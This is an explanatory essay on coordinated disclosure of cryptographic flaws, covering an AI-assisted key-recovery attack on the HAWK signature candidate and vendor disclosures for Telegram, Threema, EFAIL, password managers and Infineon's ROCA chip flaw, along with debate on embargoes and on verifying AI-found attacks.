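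Stephen Weis of Anthropic opened that thread on 28 July, the day the company released its paper and code. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor, a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result had held up to an independent check, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the first post. NIST now marks HAWK as withdrawn by its submission team. Anthropic's paper went to ePrint on 3 August, after the withdrawal.

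### How a hidden symmetry halves the problem

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A basis is a set of arrows from the origin that can be added and subtracted to reach every point in the grid. HAWK uses the simplest grid, the points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. The secret key is a basis for this grid. The public key gives the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, but not their directions. To forge signatures, an attacker must find any basis of the grid that fits those lengths and angles.

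The usual way to find them is to take one block of dimensions after another and find the grid point closest to the origin in each, which is called solving the shortest vector problem (SVP). The work grows exponentially with block size, so halving the block roughly halves the exponent. HAWK-512 has a lattice of 1,024 dimensions, and its designers calculated that an attacker would need blocks of 452 dimensions.

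Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, reduce that to 257 in three steps:

1. HAWK's keys consist of polynomials in a number ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power but preserves all the rules of arithmetic. Doing this to the secret key *B* gives a kind of mirror image, τ(*B*). The attacker knows neither of them, but can write down equations for the matrix *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*) that turns one into the other, using only the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with *n* dimensions instead of 2*n*, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors.
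2. The new lattice is almost an ordinary whole-number grid. After rescaling, its points are 1 apart in *n*/2 + 1 directions and √2 apart in the rest. In 2023 Ducas had published a method for recovering a disguised whole-number grid by solving SVP in about half its dimensions. An adapted version finds all the shortest vectors of the new lattice, with no SVP problem larger than *n*/2 + 1 dimensions. There are *n* + 2 of these vectors, and checking which entries are odd or even picks out *V* and −*V*.
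3. *V* provides the extra symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed. The points of the original lattice that this symmetry leaves in place form another disguised grid of *n* dimensions. The attacker runs Ducas's method on it, again in at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, and assembles a working key from the result.

Most of the components were therefore already published, and Ducas, whose algorithm appears in two of the three steps, had helped design HAWK. Van Gent told Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that he now thinks he and Pulles were only one modest step short. Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close.

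| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | challenge for cryptanalysts | proposed for real use | proposed for real use |
| SVP dimension before | 211 | 452 | 940 |
| SVP dimension after | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| Estimated cost before | 2^64 | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| Estimated cost after | 2^38 | 2^108 | 2^182 |

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a challenge for attackers and never proposed using it to protect anything. Anthropic's program recovered keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At a billion steps per second on each core, that is about 2^50 steps, far more than the 2^38 in the table. The table's HAWK-256 figures come from Anthropic's announcement and use a simpler measure than the others. For a single SVP calculation at this size, Straznickas and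 Weis give 2^62 before the attack and 2^38 after it by the simple measure, or 2^74 and 2^52 when they count logic operations.

The attack is still impractical against the sizes meant for real use, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. They can prove, assuming the standard cost model, that breaking it takes at most 2^108 steps, and a less rigorous estimate is nearer 2^81. Even 2^81 steps would take a million processors about 77 years at a billion steps per second each.

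The HAWK team could have restored the lost security by doubling the parameters or switching to a more complicated lattice structure, but it told the forum that either change would make HAWK uncompetitive. One participant in the thread had already pointed out that the public key and signature of HAWK's largest version together took up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, a lattice scheme that NIST had standardized. Rainbow's candidacy had ended similarly in 2022, because its repaired version had little advantage over the older scheme it came from.

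### What the private weeks achieved

The private period lasted between 28 and 57 days, depending on when in June Anthropic contacted the designers. Designers ordinarily get some notice, even for candidates. David Jao had seen the attack on SIKE before its release, and the researchers who attacked RYDE told its team. Anthropic gave unusually long notice and also involved governments and companies that had no part in the design.

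Anthropic had good reason to want the designers' help, because its researchers were not specialists in lattices and an AI model had made most of the mathematical discoveries. The HAWK designers, including Thomas Pornin, reviewed the paper. Straznickas and Weis were most grateful for the designers' advice on crediting earlier research, which they say is harder when an AI has helped. The attack was assembled largely from other people's methods, and some of those people could easily have gone uncredited. The private warning also gave the HAWK team time to consider repairs before it had to answer questions about them, which probably explains how it could withdraw within a day.

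But the designers' review was less necessary for HAWK than for RYDE, where nobody could test the attack by running it. Anthropic had a program that produced working HAWK-256 keys in an afternoon. The proof for larger keys still needed an expert reader, but a week or two of review might have been enough, and the readers of pqc-forum could have done it as well.

Because the warning was private, Saarinen and the researchers who proposed the polynomial-time attack were studying HAWK in late June and July without knowing what its designers knew. Their work wasn't all wasted, since a real polynomial-time attack would have mattered even if Anthropic had already found a slower one. The delay affected Luo more. Luo's attack leaves an SVP problem of 3*n*/4 + 1 dimensions, or 385 for HAWK-512, and by the date on the draft Anthropic already had one of 257. If Anthropic had published in June, Luo could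 have started from the better result.

The delay also left less time for anyone who might have repaired HAWK. NIST had given third-round teams until 14 August to submit changes to their schemes, according to the pqc-forum index. Publication on 28 July left outside experts 17 days to look for a repair, instead of the six to eleven weeks they would have had after publication in June. They had at least one idea to examine, because Straznickas and Weis identify number systems that lack the symmetry their attack uses. More time might not have saved HAWK. Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting blockchains from quantum computers, reports that NIST warned that significant changes could mean a scheme was not mature enough to standardize. But after SIKE was broken, outsiders needed less than two weeks to settle whether a random starting curve could save it.

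Secrecy might also have led somebody to adopt a weakened scheme. Project Eleven had named HAWK as one of the two third-round candidates most directly suited to existing blockchains, but advised that neither was ready for production. A developer who started building a prototype in June would have lost some weeks of work, though there's no sign that anyone did. People who received advance copies could have avoided this, which gave them a small advantage over everyone else.

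None of this seems to have caused a dispute. Two detailed accounts of the forum thread, by Qtonic Quantum and in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, mention no objection to the private period, and both treat it as normal. Cong Ling, who co-authored the June paper and earlier work on reducing HAWK's dimension, had more cause to complain than most. In the message of 30 July that Saarinen reproduces, Ling writes of being "outpaced by AI" but does not criticize Anthropic for keeping the result private.

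Anthropic probably had a stronger reason to delay revealing what its AI model could do than to delay publishing the attack on HAWK. It was about to show that the model could find flaws in cryptographic designs that experts had missed, and it says it used the time to discuss the implications with government and industry. It also asks how researchers should react if a model breaks a system that people depend on. Those discussions may well have been worthwhile, but they did not require keeping HAWK's weakness secret from other cryptographers. Anthropic could have published the attack and withheld the details of how the model found it.

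An embargo on a result like this is also hard to maintain. The missing step was small, NIST had publicly asked people to look in the right area, and many organizations can afford $100,000. Luo came close using a different company's model before the private period ended. According to Leiden University, a human researcher reached results similar to Anthropic's later in the week of the announcement. If someone else had finished a little earlier, Anthropic would have lost its priority and the coordinated date would have served no purpose.

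### DEFIv2: an attack in public that nobody noticed

An attack on a related scheme stayed out of public view for longer, without any agreement to keep it private. DEFI is a signature scheme by Martin Feussner and Igor Semaev. Like HAWK, it hides a simple lattice behind a change of basis, but it measures distance differently, so some squared lengths are negative. Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen broke the first version soon after it appeared in May 2024. That November, Feussner and Semaev (2024) posted a second version, DEFIv2, to pqc-forum in *Revised Digital Signature Scheme*, with a challenge for anyone who wanted to break it.

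Nobody replied in the thread for almost 18 months. Then, on 4 May 2026, Kevin Pucci posted solutions to two DEFIv2 challenges and promised details later. Each solution was a secret matrix with a few lines of code that multiplied it out and compared the result with the public key, so readers could confirm in seconds that Pucci had an attack without knowing how it worked.

Ling answered the next morning. Markus Kirschmer, Ling and Ali Sadreddin had already broken DEFIv2. They had submitted their paper on 13 February to CRYPTO, one of the IACR's main conferences, which had since accepted it. Ling said they had published their attack code on GitHub at the same time. They had since broken a larger version too, which took 15 days on a PC. They had just submitted the paper to ePrint, and it would be online soon.

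By Ling's account, the code had been public since 13 February, but the paper explaining it only reached ePrint 81 days later. In practice, the attack became known on 5 May, when Ling told pqc-forum. Anyone who had searched GitHub for DEFIv2 might have found the code before then, but a single earlier message to the forum would have reached the people most likely to care.

Ling gives no reason for the wait and doesn't mention a private warning to Feussner and Semaev. The IACR's guidelines had encouraged authors to post their submissions to ePrint as soon as possible. Pucci may have spent weeks solving a problem that others had already solved, and may have had to share the credit or lose it. The delay was longer than Anthropic's, and it is harder to see what anyone gained from it, since the designers had no more chance than the public to check the work. Making the code public did not amount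 to immediate open posting in any useful sense, because an attack on a candidate also has to reach the people evaluating that candidate.

### Checking attacks that AI finds

Readers don't have to trust whoever produced Pucci's matrices or Anthropic's HAWK-256 keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, made this point on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the day after Anthropic's announcement. When an attack runs in a few hours, its finders can release the code so anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs messages. A claimed speedup of an attack that nobody can run is much harder to verify. Green warns that AI models are better at producing results that merely look real than at producing real ones.

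Anthropic published results on HAWK, a proposed scheme, and AES, a deployed one, on the same day. The AES result was an attack on a weakened version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study reduced versions to measure the full cipher's safety margin. The attacker would need to choose 2^105 messages and have them all encrypted under a single key, so nobody can run the attack. Claude developed it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

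The size of the improvement on seven-round AES depends on what is counted. Anthropic describes the attack as 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, from 2013, but that compares only computing time, and the number of messages required has not changed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* counts time and data together and finds an improvement of 2.7 bits, or roughly a factor of six. Anthropic's researchers ran the complete method against a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and measured separate parts of the attack on real seven-round AES. These tests make an outright mistake less likely, but the total for the full attack is still a projection.

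Participants in the HAWK thread turned to this problem within hours. Saarinen argued that anyone who publishes an AI-assisted attack should supply either a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration against a scaled-down target. Apon wanted the community to agree on rules for judging such claims, because otherwise there would soon be more claims than people could review. He modeled this idea on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong.

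Straznickas and Weis would have passed Saarinen's test. Besides the HAWK-256 keys, they ran their program on smaller lattices with *n* from 16 to 128, which took between 0.7 seconds and 8.6 minutes on one processor core. The June attack on HAWK would have failed the test, although researchers rather than a model had proposed it. Saarinen took two days to find by experiment that the attack's fourth assumption was wrong, and those researchers could have run the same experiment before posting. They did label the result honestly, though, and strictly requiring the test would have kept others from seeing their ideas, some of which may still be useful.

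Computer-checked proofs have limits too. Programs such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but Green points out that an expert still has to check that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. The theorem may also leave out an attack's running time, which matters most. A proof that HAWK reduces to SVP in *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, for example, doesn't establish how long a real machine takes to solve SVP. Researchers estimate that from experiments and models of the computing resources required. Saarinen nevertheless expects conferences that already ask authors for their code to begin asking for checkable proofs too.

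AI models will give reviewers many attacks to check. On 20 July researchers from ETH Zurich, three other universities and Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 cryptographic schemes and puzzles for testing AI models. Each of five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength ones. Two Claude models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption design, after two queries to a system using it. Another model found a mistake in the published security proof of KINDI, an earlier design for exchanging keys, and turned it into a working attack. Neither scheme had become a deployed standard.

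Saarinen also reported that, with AI assistance, he had extended an existing attack on some versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. He used it to solve old challenges from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and published the secret keys as evidence. One challenge, still unsolved when the contest closed in 2024, took just over six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only for particular parameters, and the keys are not evidence that it breaks Classic McEliece, a version that ISO standardized in 2026.

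A different paper from 2026 raises a more serious possibility for Classic McEliece, but with much weaker evidence. Its four authors found a way to tell McEliece public keys from random data and sketched how an attacker might then decrypt messages. They had not managed to test the whole attack, even on small examples. Saarinen complained in August that everyone was already acting as if the scheme were broken, although he had found no convincing evidence for or against the attack.

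## Telegram and Threema: warning the makers of messaging apps

Messaging apps have millions of users, whereas nobody relied on HAWK or DEFIv2. Kenneth Paterson's group at ETH Zurich helped to privately warn Telegram in 2021 and Threema in 2022. Both companies changed their software before the findings came out, then told the public that the flaws had posed little danger.

### Telegram's four weaknesses

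Telegram had more than 500 million monthly users in 2021. Martin Albrecht, Lenka Mareková, Paterson and Igors Stepanovs chose to study it because earlier research had shown that protesters in Hong Kong were organizing through its large group chats. The protesters made almost no use of Telegram's optional end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company. Albrecht and Paterson explain that the groups depended on MTProto, Telegram's own protocol for protecting traffic between a user's device and its servers.

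The researchers reported four weaknesses to Telegram in April 2021, according to CyberScoop's *Cryptographers unearth vulnerabilities in Telegram’s encryption protocol*. The most significant let an attacker reorder the messages a device sent to the server, so someone who had said yes to pizza and no to a crime might appear to have agreed to the crime. Another could, in special circumstances, let an attacker tell which of two messages a device had encrypted.

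The other two involved timing. An attacker might recover some of a message's text by measuring how long an app took to process it, but only after learning two random 64-bit numbers that Telegram changes every hour. The second attack targeted the exchange that sets up new keys, and required about 2^32 (four billion) requests to the server before a single exchange had finished.

Telegram's *MTProto Analysis* lists the company's changes. In June, Telegram updated its apps against the first timing attack. In July, it began sending the server's critical replies after a measured delay and gave its apps a stronger method of encrypting the secret used to set up keys. It refused to enforce a strict order on all messages, because its servers need to handle several connections at once and an attacker cannot see which messages it is reordering. But if an app specifies an order for certain requests and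 one is delayed too long, the server now returns an error instead of ignoring the order.

Royal Holloway's *New research shows cryptographic vulnerabilities on popular messaging platform Telegram* made the weaknesses public on 16 July. Spadafora's *Researchers discover security flaws in Telegram encryption protocol* reproduces Telegram's response that "none of the changes were critical" because nobody had found a way to decipher or tamper with messages. That is true only if reordering a conversation doesn't count as tampering. The two sides roughly agreed on the danger, since the universities had also called the immediate risk low for most users, but they disagreed about what the research had shown. The universities emphasized that Telegram fell short of the guarantees of other widely used protocols. Telegram said the central result was that MTProto can be secure if programmers take special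 care, though the researchers' proof applied to the repaired protocol.

The proof also left out the key exchange. *Analysis of the Telegram Key Exchange*, by Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues, supplied a proof for that part in March 2025, more than three and a half years after Telegram had changed it. Telegram removed the known attacks within three months, but showing that the new version was sound took much longer.

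### How a text message could give away a Threema account

Threema is far smaller, with over 10 million users, but the Swiss army requires it for official communications, and Olaf Scholz used it when he was German chancellor. Kien Tuong Truong analysed its cryptography for his master's thesis, supervised by Paterson and Matteo Scarlata. *Three Lessons From Threema*, by Paterson, Scarlata and Truong, describes seven attacks, one of which another researcher had already reported.

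| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do | What Threema changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen session key | a temporary key from the victim's app and a recording of a login | log in as the victim indefinitely | replaced the login protocol and stopped reusing temporary keys |
| Forged login | a victim who sends a prepared text message | log in as the victim indefinitely | replaced the login protocol and blocked the accounts the attack needs |
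| Reordering and deletion | control of Threema's server | reorder or withhold messages | added Ibex, a new protocol that detects this |
| Replay | control of the server and a victim who has reinstalled the app | deliver old messages again | added Ibex |
| "Kompromat" | control of the server | forge a message from one user to another | fixed it in 2021, after the earlier report |
| Key export | a few seconds with an unlocked phone and app | copy the account and read future messages | improved the warning about logins from another device |
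| Backup size | an unlocked phone for about 11 hours and a view of its network traffic | recover the victim's private key | stopped compressing backups |

The forged login exploits a value called a vouch box. To log in, a Threema app creates a temporary public-private key pair. It then makes the vouch box by encrypting the temporary public key under a secret that only the app and the server can compute, each from its own long-term private key and the other's public key. If the vouch box decrypts correctly, the server accepts that the login comes from the right user.

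Threema used the same method for messages between users, with a secret computed from the sender's private key and the recipient's public key. Suppose an attacker has an account with a copy of the server's public key. The victim's app will then encrypt messages to the attacker under the same secret it uses for its vouch boxes. The attacker can't decrypt these messages, but can pass one to the server as a vouch box if its contents are a public key whose private key the attacker knows.

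The researchers easily claimed the server's public key by registering it to an account they named *LYTAAAS, for "Lose Your Threema Account As A Service". They used a gateway that Threema sold to companies for sending automated messages, where customers could register a public key without proving that they held the private one.

Finding a suitable public key to send took much more work. Threema's app put a byte with the value 1 before each text message and padding of random length, from 1 to 254 bytes, after it. If the padding was one byte long, that byte also had the value 1. The researchers therefore needed a 32-byte public key that began and ended with this byte and had 30 printable characters in between, which is true of about one key in 2^51. They found one after 2^50 attempts, which would take a single processor core roughly 8,100 days. In a podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's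 *Threema with Kenny Paterson, Matteo Scarlata and Kien Tuong Truong* (2023), they admit that they had to run the search twice because Truong had swapped two variables, which made the first key useless.

The attacker then persuades the victim to send the 30 characters, perhaps as a code for claiming a prize. Only one message in 254 has the right padding, so the victim must send the text about 200 times before the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of success. After one success, the attacker can log in as the victim permanently. The messages remain encrypted, but the attacker can see who is writing to the victim and when, and can keep messages from reaching the victim by confirming their receipt before the victim's phone connects.

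### What the delay protected

The researchers printed the key pair, including the private key, in their paper. If they had published it in October 2022, readers could have skipped the part of the attack that required the most computation. They would still have needed a gateway account and a very patient victim, so a mass attack on Threema's users was unlikely. But a victim would probably have noticed nothing, and only Threema could change how its server accepted logins. Leaving out the key pair would not have delayed attackers for long, since an attacker with a thousand rented cores could expect to find another in a couple of weeks.

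While the attack was still private, the researchers also found that Threema's first fix was incomplete. After receiving the report, the company blocked the account that used the server's public key. Paterson told Security Cryptography Whatever that the researchers then registered a slightly different key, and the attack worked again. On Threema's elliptic curve, adding certain points to a public key changes the key but leaves the shared secrets the same. If the attack had already been public, somebody else could have found this way around the block.

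Waiting was harder to justify for the key export attack. Anyone who picked up an unlocked phone could use a menu in the app to save the owner's private key under a new password. Paterson and colleagues consider this the attack most likely to have been used in practice, and mention abusive partners among the possible attackers. Users could have protected themselves immediately by setting a PIN in the app. An early public reminder to do so would have told attackers little, because everyone could already see the export feature.

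The researchers sent Threema their findings on 3 October 2022 and proposed the usual 90 days before publication. Threema acknowledged the report the same day, and the two sides soon met. They agreed that Threema would release its first fixes by the end of the year and that publication and the remaining fixes would follow in early 2023. The new versions for Android and iPhone came out on 29 November. In December, according to the researchers' website, *Three Lessons from Threema*, the two sides settled on 9 January as the publication date. This was 98 days after the report and gave users 41 days to install the update.

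A second disclosure went less smoothly. One version of the forged login used a flaw in Zip4j, a library that Threema's Android app used to make backup files. The researchers told Zip4j's developer on 8 October and proposed a 60-day disclosure period. A public advisory appeared on 10 January, but the fixed version came out only on 26 January, 110 days after the report. Threema's users already had a login protocol that stopped the attack, but other programs that used Zip4j had no fix for 16 days after the advisory.

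### Threema's public reply

The researchers had enjoyed working with Threema until publication. Its staff answered emails within hours, showed them around the office and credited them in the app's release notes. On 9 January the company wrote on Twitter that academia apparently forces "researchers and even students to hopelessly oversell their findings". Paterson called this "unexpectedly dismissive", according to The Daily Swig's *‘Condescending’ response to vulnerability disclosure angers infosec community* (2023).

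SecurityWeek reports that Threema published a longer reply, *Statement on ETH Findings*, the same day. The company thanked the researchers but denied that any of the attacks had "ever had any considerable real-world impact". Some of its arguments were fair. The researchers knew of no practical way to steal a session key, and Threema could confirm from its records that nobody else had registered a gateway account with the server's public key.

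Elsewhere the company made the attacks sound harder than they were. Its main example of an unrealistic requirement was twelve hours with an unlocked phone. The backup attack needs that long, but the key export takes seconds. The company said forging a login would take about 8,000 processor cores running for a week, nearly seven times the researchers' figure, and didn't mention that one key would work against every user. It also answered the reordering and replay attacks by pointing to Ibex, which was still optional when the researchers wrote their paper.

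Threema had also called the paper a study of its "old" protocol. Schneier (2023), in *Security Analysis of Threema*, replied that the protocol was old only because the researchers had reported its flaws and Threema had updated it. He is right about the login protocol but less fair about Ibex, which Threema had spent a year and a half developing and which the researchers agree was independent of their work.

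Publishing without warning would have put Threema's users at risk, and it probably would not have made the company's response more polite, since a dismissive tweet takes only minutes to write. An opponent of embargoes could still argue that the researchers had given Threema 98 days to prepare its defence. By the time anybody read the paper, the company could truthfully say that an updated app was safe, and a flaw sounds much less alarming once it is fixed. But the researchers used the same 98 days to build a website and speak to a journalist from a major Swiss newspaper. They could also show working demonstrations of most of the attacks and give the date of each step.

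Researchers can also point out that a fix doesn't undo earlier harm. Threema has turned compression off, but anyone who recorded the sizes of a user's old backups still has some information about that user's private key. The *Three Lessons from Threema* website warns that some of the flaws may have existed for a long time before anyone reported them.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Daily Swig that researchers might become less willing to cooperate if companies took this attitude. That would be understandable, but it would punish users for the companies' behavior. If researchers owe their duty to users, as Albrecht and Paterson believe, they still owe it when a vendor is rude.

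### Advice for dealing with vendors

Albrecht and Paterson recommend that, before contacting anyone, researchers agree among themselves whom they feel responsible to and, based on how people use the product, what kind of attacker to consider. Vendors often want to define the attacker themselves. The messaging app Bridgefy was promoted for disaster areas, but its makers also repeated media reports that protesters were using it, and protesters face much more determined attackers. Within two years, Albrecht and three co-authors broke its protocol, the company fixed it, and Albrecht, Paterson and another colleague broke it again.

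A working demonstration makes it much easier to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious, though it can take several months to build. Some vendors have never received a report of such a flaw and have no procedure for handling one. Albrecht and Paterson suggest that researchers offer informal advice on repairs and review the patches. Researchers can keep control of the publication date and still negotiate it. The ETH team proposed a 90-day wait before publication to Threema, and both sides accepted a slightly later date once the main fixes were out.

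A bounty can limit a researcher's control over publication. According to an account published by LevelBlue, Telegram offered a bounty to a security researcher who had reported a flaw in its Mac app, but the contract forbade publishing any of the findings. Telegram confirmed that the ban covered disclosure in any form. Telegram offers from $100 to $100,000 or more for reports that lead to changes, so researchers who insist on publishing may give up a substantial payment.

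Albrecht and Paterson also warn that vendors tend to play down a flaw as the agreed date approaches and the conversation moves from engineers to senior managers such as the chief executive. Paterson gave a similar explanation for Threema's tweet. Researchers are tempted to exaggerate, because a dramatic flaw brings prestige. Doing so may frighten users away from a sound product and towards a worse one.

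Before publication, the two usually contact a journalist and explain what is broken and what isn't. Sometimes they also set up a website that explains the flaws, the disclosure and the state of the patches in less technical terms. They regard logos and stickers as "highly optional". When a vendor has handled a report well, they say so publicly, as they do with MEGA.

They doubt that shaming the others works. In their experience, public criticism of a vendor's cryptography doesn't make its product less popular. If that is generally true, researchers can't count on the threat of bad publicity to make a vendor act, and a firm deadline matters mainly because it means users will eventually learn of the flaw.

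### EFAIL: an embargo that broke a day early

Publicity can also end an embargo. EFAIL was a group of flaws in both main standards for encrypted email, PGP and S/MIME. The flaws let an attacker recover the full text of encrypted messages if the email program was vulnerable. The researchers planned to publish on 15 May 2018, but early on 14 May one of them tweeted about the flaws, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published a teaser. Within hours people had found the link to the paper, according to TechTarget's *Efail disclosure troubles highlight branded vulnerability issues*.

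The embargo had lasted about six months, since the researchers first told a PGP developer in November 2017. Losing the last day probably did little damage, but the confused publicity did more. The EFF's post mentioned PGP 51 times and S/MIME once, although S/MIME was vulnerable in every email program and the risk with PGP depended on the program. Matthew Green considered S/MIME the real story, since many companies use it for confidential email.

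Project Zero's early notices, which contain no technical details, have apparently caused no such trouble. The EFAIL announcements, by contrast, encouraged people to look for a paper that was already finished and that they could find.

Fixing EFAIL also required many independent developers to repair their email programs, whereas Threema controlled both its apps and its server. Werner Koch, the main author of the PGP program GnuPG, first said nobody had contacted him, then searched his old email and found the notice from November. It had not worried him much, because GnuPG already printed a warning when a message lacked the check that detects tampering, and he thought email programs that ignored the warning were at fault. The developers of NeoPG, a smaller offshoot of GnuPG, had been told in January and described the experience as outstanding.

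Researchers who warn many vendors need a dated record of whom they told. They also need to tell each vendor what to change, because vendors can easily treat a warning about a shared standard as somebody else's problem.

### Password managers and the conference calendar

Paterson and Scarlata continued to cooperate with vendors despite Threema's response. With Giovanni Torrisi and Matilda Backendal, they next examined cloud-based password managers, which store a user's passwords in an encrypted vault on a company's server. They published their results on 16 February 2026 after a coordinated 90-day disclosure process, according to CyberInsider. The three main products they studied, Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane, have more than 60 million users between them.

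heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based Password Managers* counts twelve attacks on Bitwarden, seven on LastPass and six on Dashlane. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Password Managers Allow Hackers to View and Change Passwords* gives a total of 27, including attacks on a fourth product, 1Password. Most of the attacks on the three main products recover passwords, and the worst expose every vault in an organization. All three companies had advertised "zero-knowledge encryption". Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, point out that this phrase has no strict technical meaning, but customers take it to mean that the company cannot read their vaults.

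The attacks assume that someone has taken over the company's server. A vendor might reply that no product can be expected to survive this, much as Threema said about unlocked phones. The researchers argued that the vendors' own promises imply protection even from a malicious server, and that attackers have repeatedly broken into such companies.

Soatok (2026), in *Cryptography Engineering Has An Intrinsic Duty of Care*, complains that vendors routinely dismiss reports as outside their threat model without ever having written a clear one. Soatok had recently published flaws in Matrix, an open messaging protocol, and accuses its developers of answering a weaker version of the findings and then declaring the real problem out of scope. This is one side's account of a heated dispute, but a written threat model would have helped both sides by letting readers check whether the attack broke a promise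 Matrix had made.

Bitwarden took a friendlier approach than Threema. Its blog post, which Grubb links to in *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, presents the work as an audit by ETH Zurich. That description is also flattering, since companies usually commission audits, and these researchers had chosen the products themselves, by number of users. In the press, The Hacker News (2026) confused zero-knowledge encryption with zero-knowledge proofs, describing it as a way of proving that one knows a secret. Mistakes like this are a good reason to brief journalists early.

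Conference schedules can also influence when academics publish. The password manager researchers had a talk at Real World Crypto in March 2026 and a paper at USENIX Security later that year, so February was a convenient time to announce their findings. The Telegram researchers don't seem to have kept quiet until a conference accepted their paper, or rushed the vendor to be ready for a talk, as a critic might suspect. The flaws became public in July 2021, about ten months before the paper appeared at IEEE S&P.

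A 90-day deadline limits how long a conference can delay disclosure, but only if researchers keep to it when their paper isn't ready. heise online remarks that vendors had apparently patched many of the password manager flaws long before publication. The wait didn't harm users who had installed those updates, but everyone else remained exposed without knowing that the updates were urgent. Researchers and vendors could reduce that risk by issuing a short security notice with each fix and leaving the full paper for the conference.

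## ROCA and Mifare Classic: flaws in chips already issued

Threema could repair its app with an update, but a chip is harder to repair because it may be inside a passport, a laptop or a car that the owner expects to keep for a decade. Researchers who find a flaw in a chip can't wait to publish until every affected device has been thrown away. In 2017 a group based mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic gave the chipmaker Infineon more than eight months' notice of a flaw now known as ROCA. More than 700,000 Estonian ID cards were still vulnerable when the group's full paper came out.

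### Primes with a recognizable structure

An RSA public key includes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the secret key. If a device chose the primes at random, nobody can factor a 2048-bit *N* with today's computers.

Infineon's library took a shortcut. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, deduced it from keys that Infineon's cards had produced, without ever seeing the code. Every prime had the form

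*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. *M* is the product of all the primes up to a fixed point, which for 2048-bit keys is 701. Only *k* and *a* differ from one prime to the next. Infineon most likely wanted to save time. A number of this form cannot be divisible by any prime up to 701, so the chip wastes less effort on testing candidates that are obviously not prime.

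The primes are weak because *M* takes up 971 of their 1,024 bits. That leaves about 53 bits for *k*, and the exponent *a* adds about 256 bits of choice. An attacker couldn't try all 2^309 combinations, but the primes' structure makes that unnecessary.

The flaw also shows in the public key. An ordinary *N* can leave any of ten remainders when divided by 11, but an Infineon *N* always leaves 1 or 10. When divided by 37, it leaves only three of the usual 36 remainders. A program can check the remainders for all the small primes in microseconds. The researchers' test recognized every one of 3 million keys from the library and flagged none of a million keys from other software. Users can run the test to check their own keys, and attackers can run it to find vulnerable ones.

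To factor a key, the researchers used Coppersmith's method, which can quickly find a prime factor of a 2048-bit *N* if the attacker knows the factor's remainder modulo some number of at least 512 bits. An attacker who guessed *a* correctly would know the remainder modulo *M*, which is far more than the method needs, but might have to make 2^255 guesses. A prime that fits the pattern for *M* also fits it for any divisor of *M*, so the researchers made the modulus smaller by leaving out the small primes that added most to the number of guesses. The smaller modulus had 553 bits and required at most about 21 billion guesses (roughly 2^34), each taking a fifth of a second.

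| Key size | Guesses | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon machines | Cost of electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^19 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 | under $0.01 |
| 1024 bits | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2048 bits | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 | $944 |
| 3072 bits | 2^99 | 3 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 | $2 × 10^26 |
| 4096 bits | 2^55 | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion | $8.6 billion |

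These are worst cases, and the average is half that. An attacker can divide the guesses among many machines, so a thousand cores would factor a typical 2048-bit key in about 26 days. Oddly, 3072-bit keys are safer than 4096-bit ones. The library used the same *M* for them as for 2048-bit keys, but Coppersmith's method needs 768 bits for a 3072-bit key, so the attacker has far fewer surplus bits to discard.

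Nemec and colleagues factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. For 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on a card, factored the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and used the time per guess to estimate how long a full attack would take. The estimate is reasonable because the attack only repeats the same step.

The library dated from 2012 at the latest, and devices that used it had passed German and American security certification. According to Nemec and colleagues, the certification process awards extra points for designs that are hard for attackers to obtain. Few outsiders had therefore seen how the chips chose primes. A method that Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published in 2006 resembles Infineon's but avoids the weakness by starting each search from a fresh random number. Cryptographers who knew that method could probably have spotted the problem if Infineon had published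 its specification.

### Estonia learns late

The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon on 1 February, according to *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page of their research centre, CRoCS. They agreed to wait eight months before disclosing it publicly, and from May they helped Infineon and other affected companies prepare.

Estonia was among the chip's most exposed users. Its citizens use their ID cards to sign contracts, see medical records and vote online, and more than half of the population of 1.3 million had a card with the flawed chip. The government says it first learned of the flaw late on 30 August, when the researchers themselves emailed the country's computer emergency team. Infineon had known for 210 days by then, and the full paper came out 61 days later.

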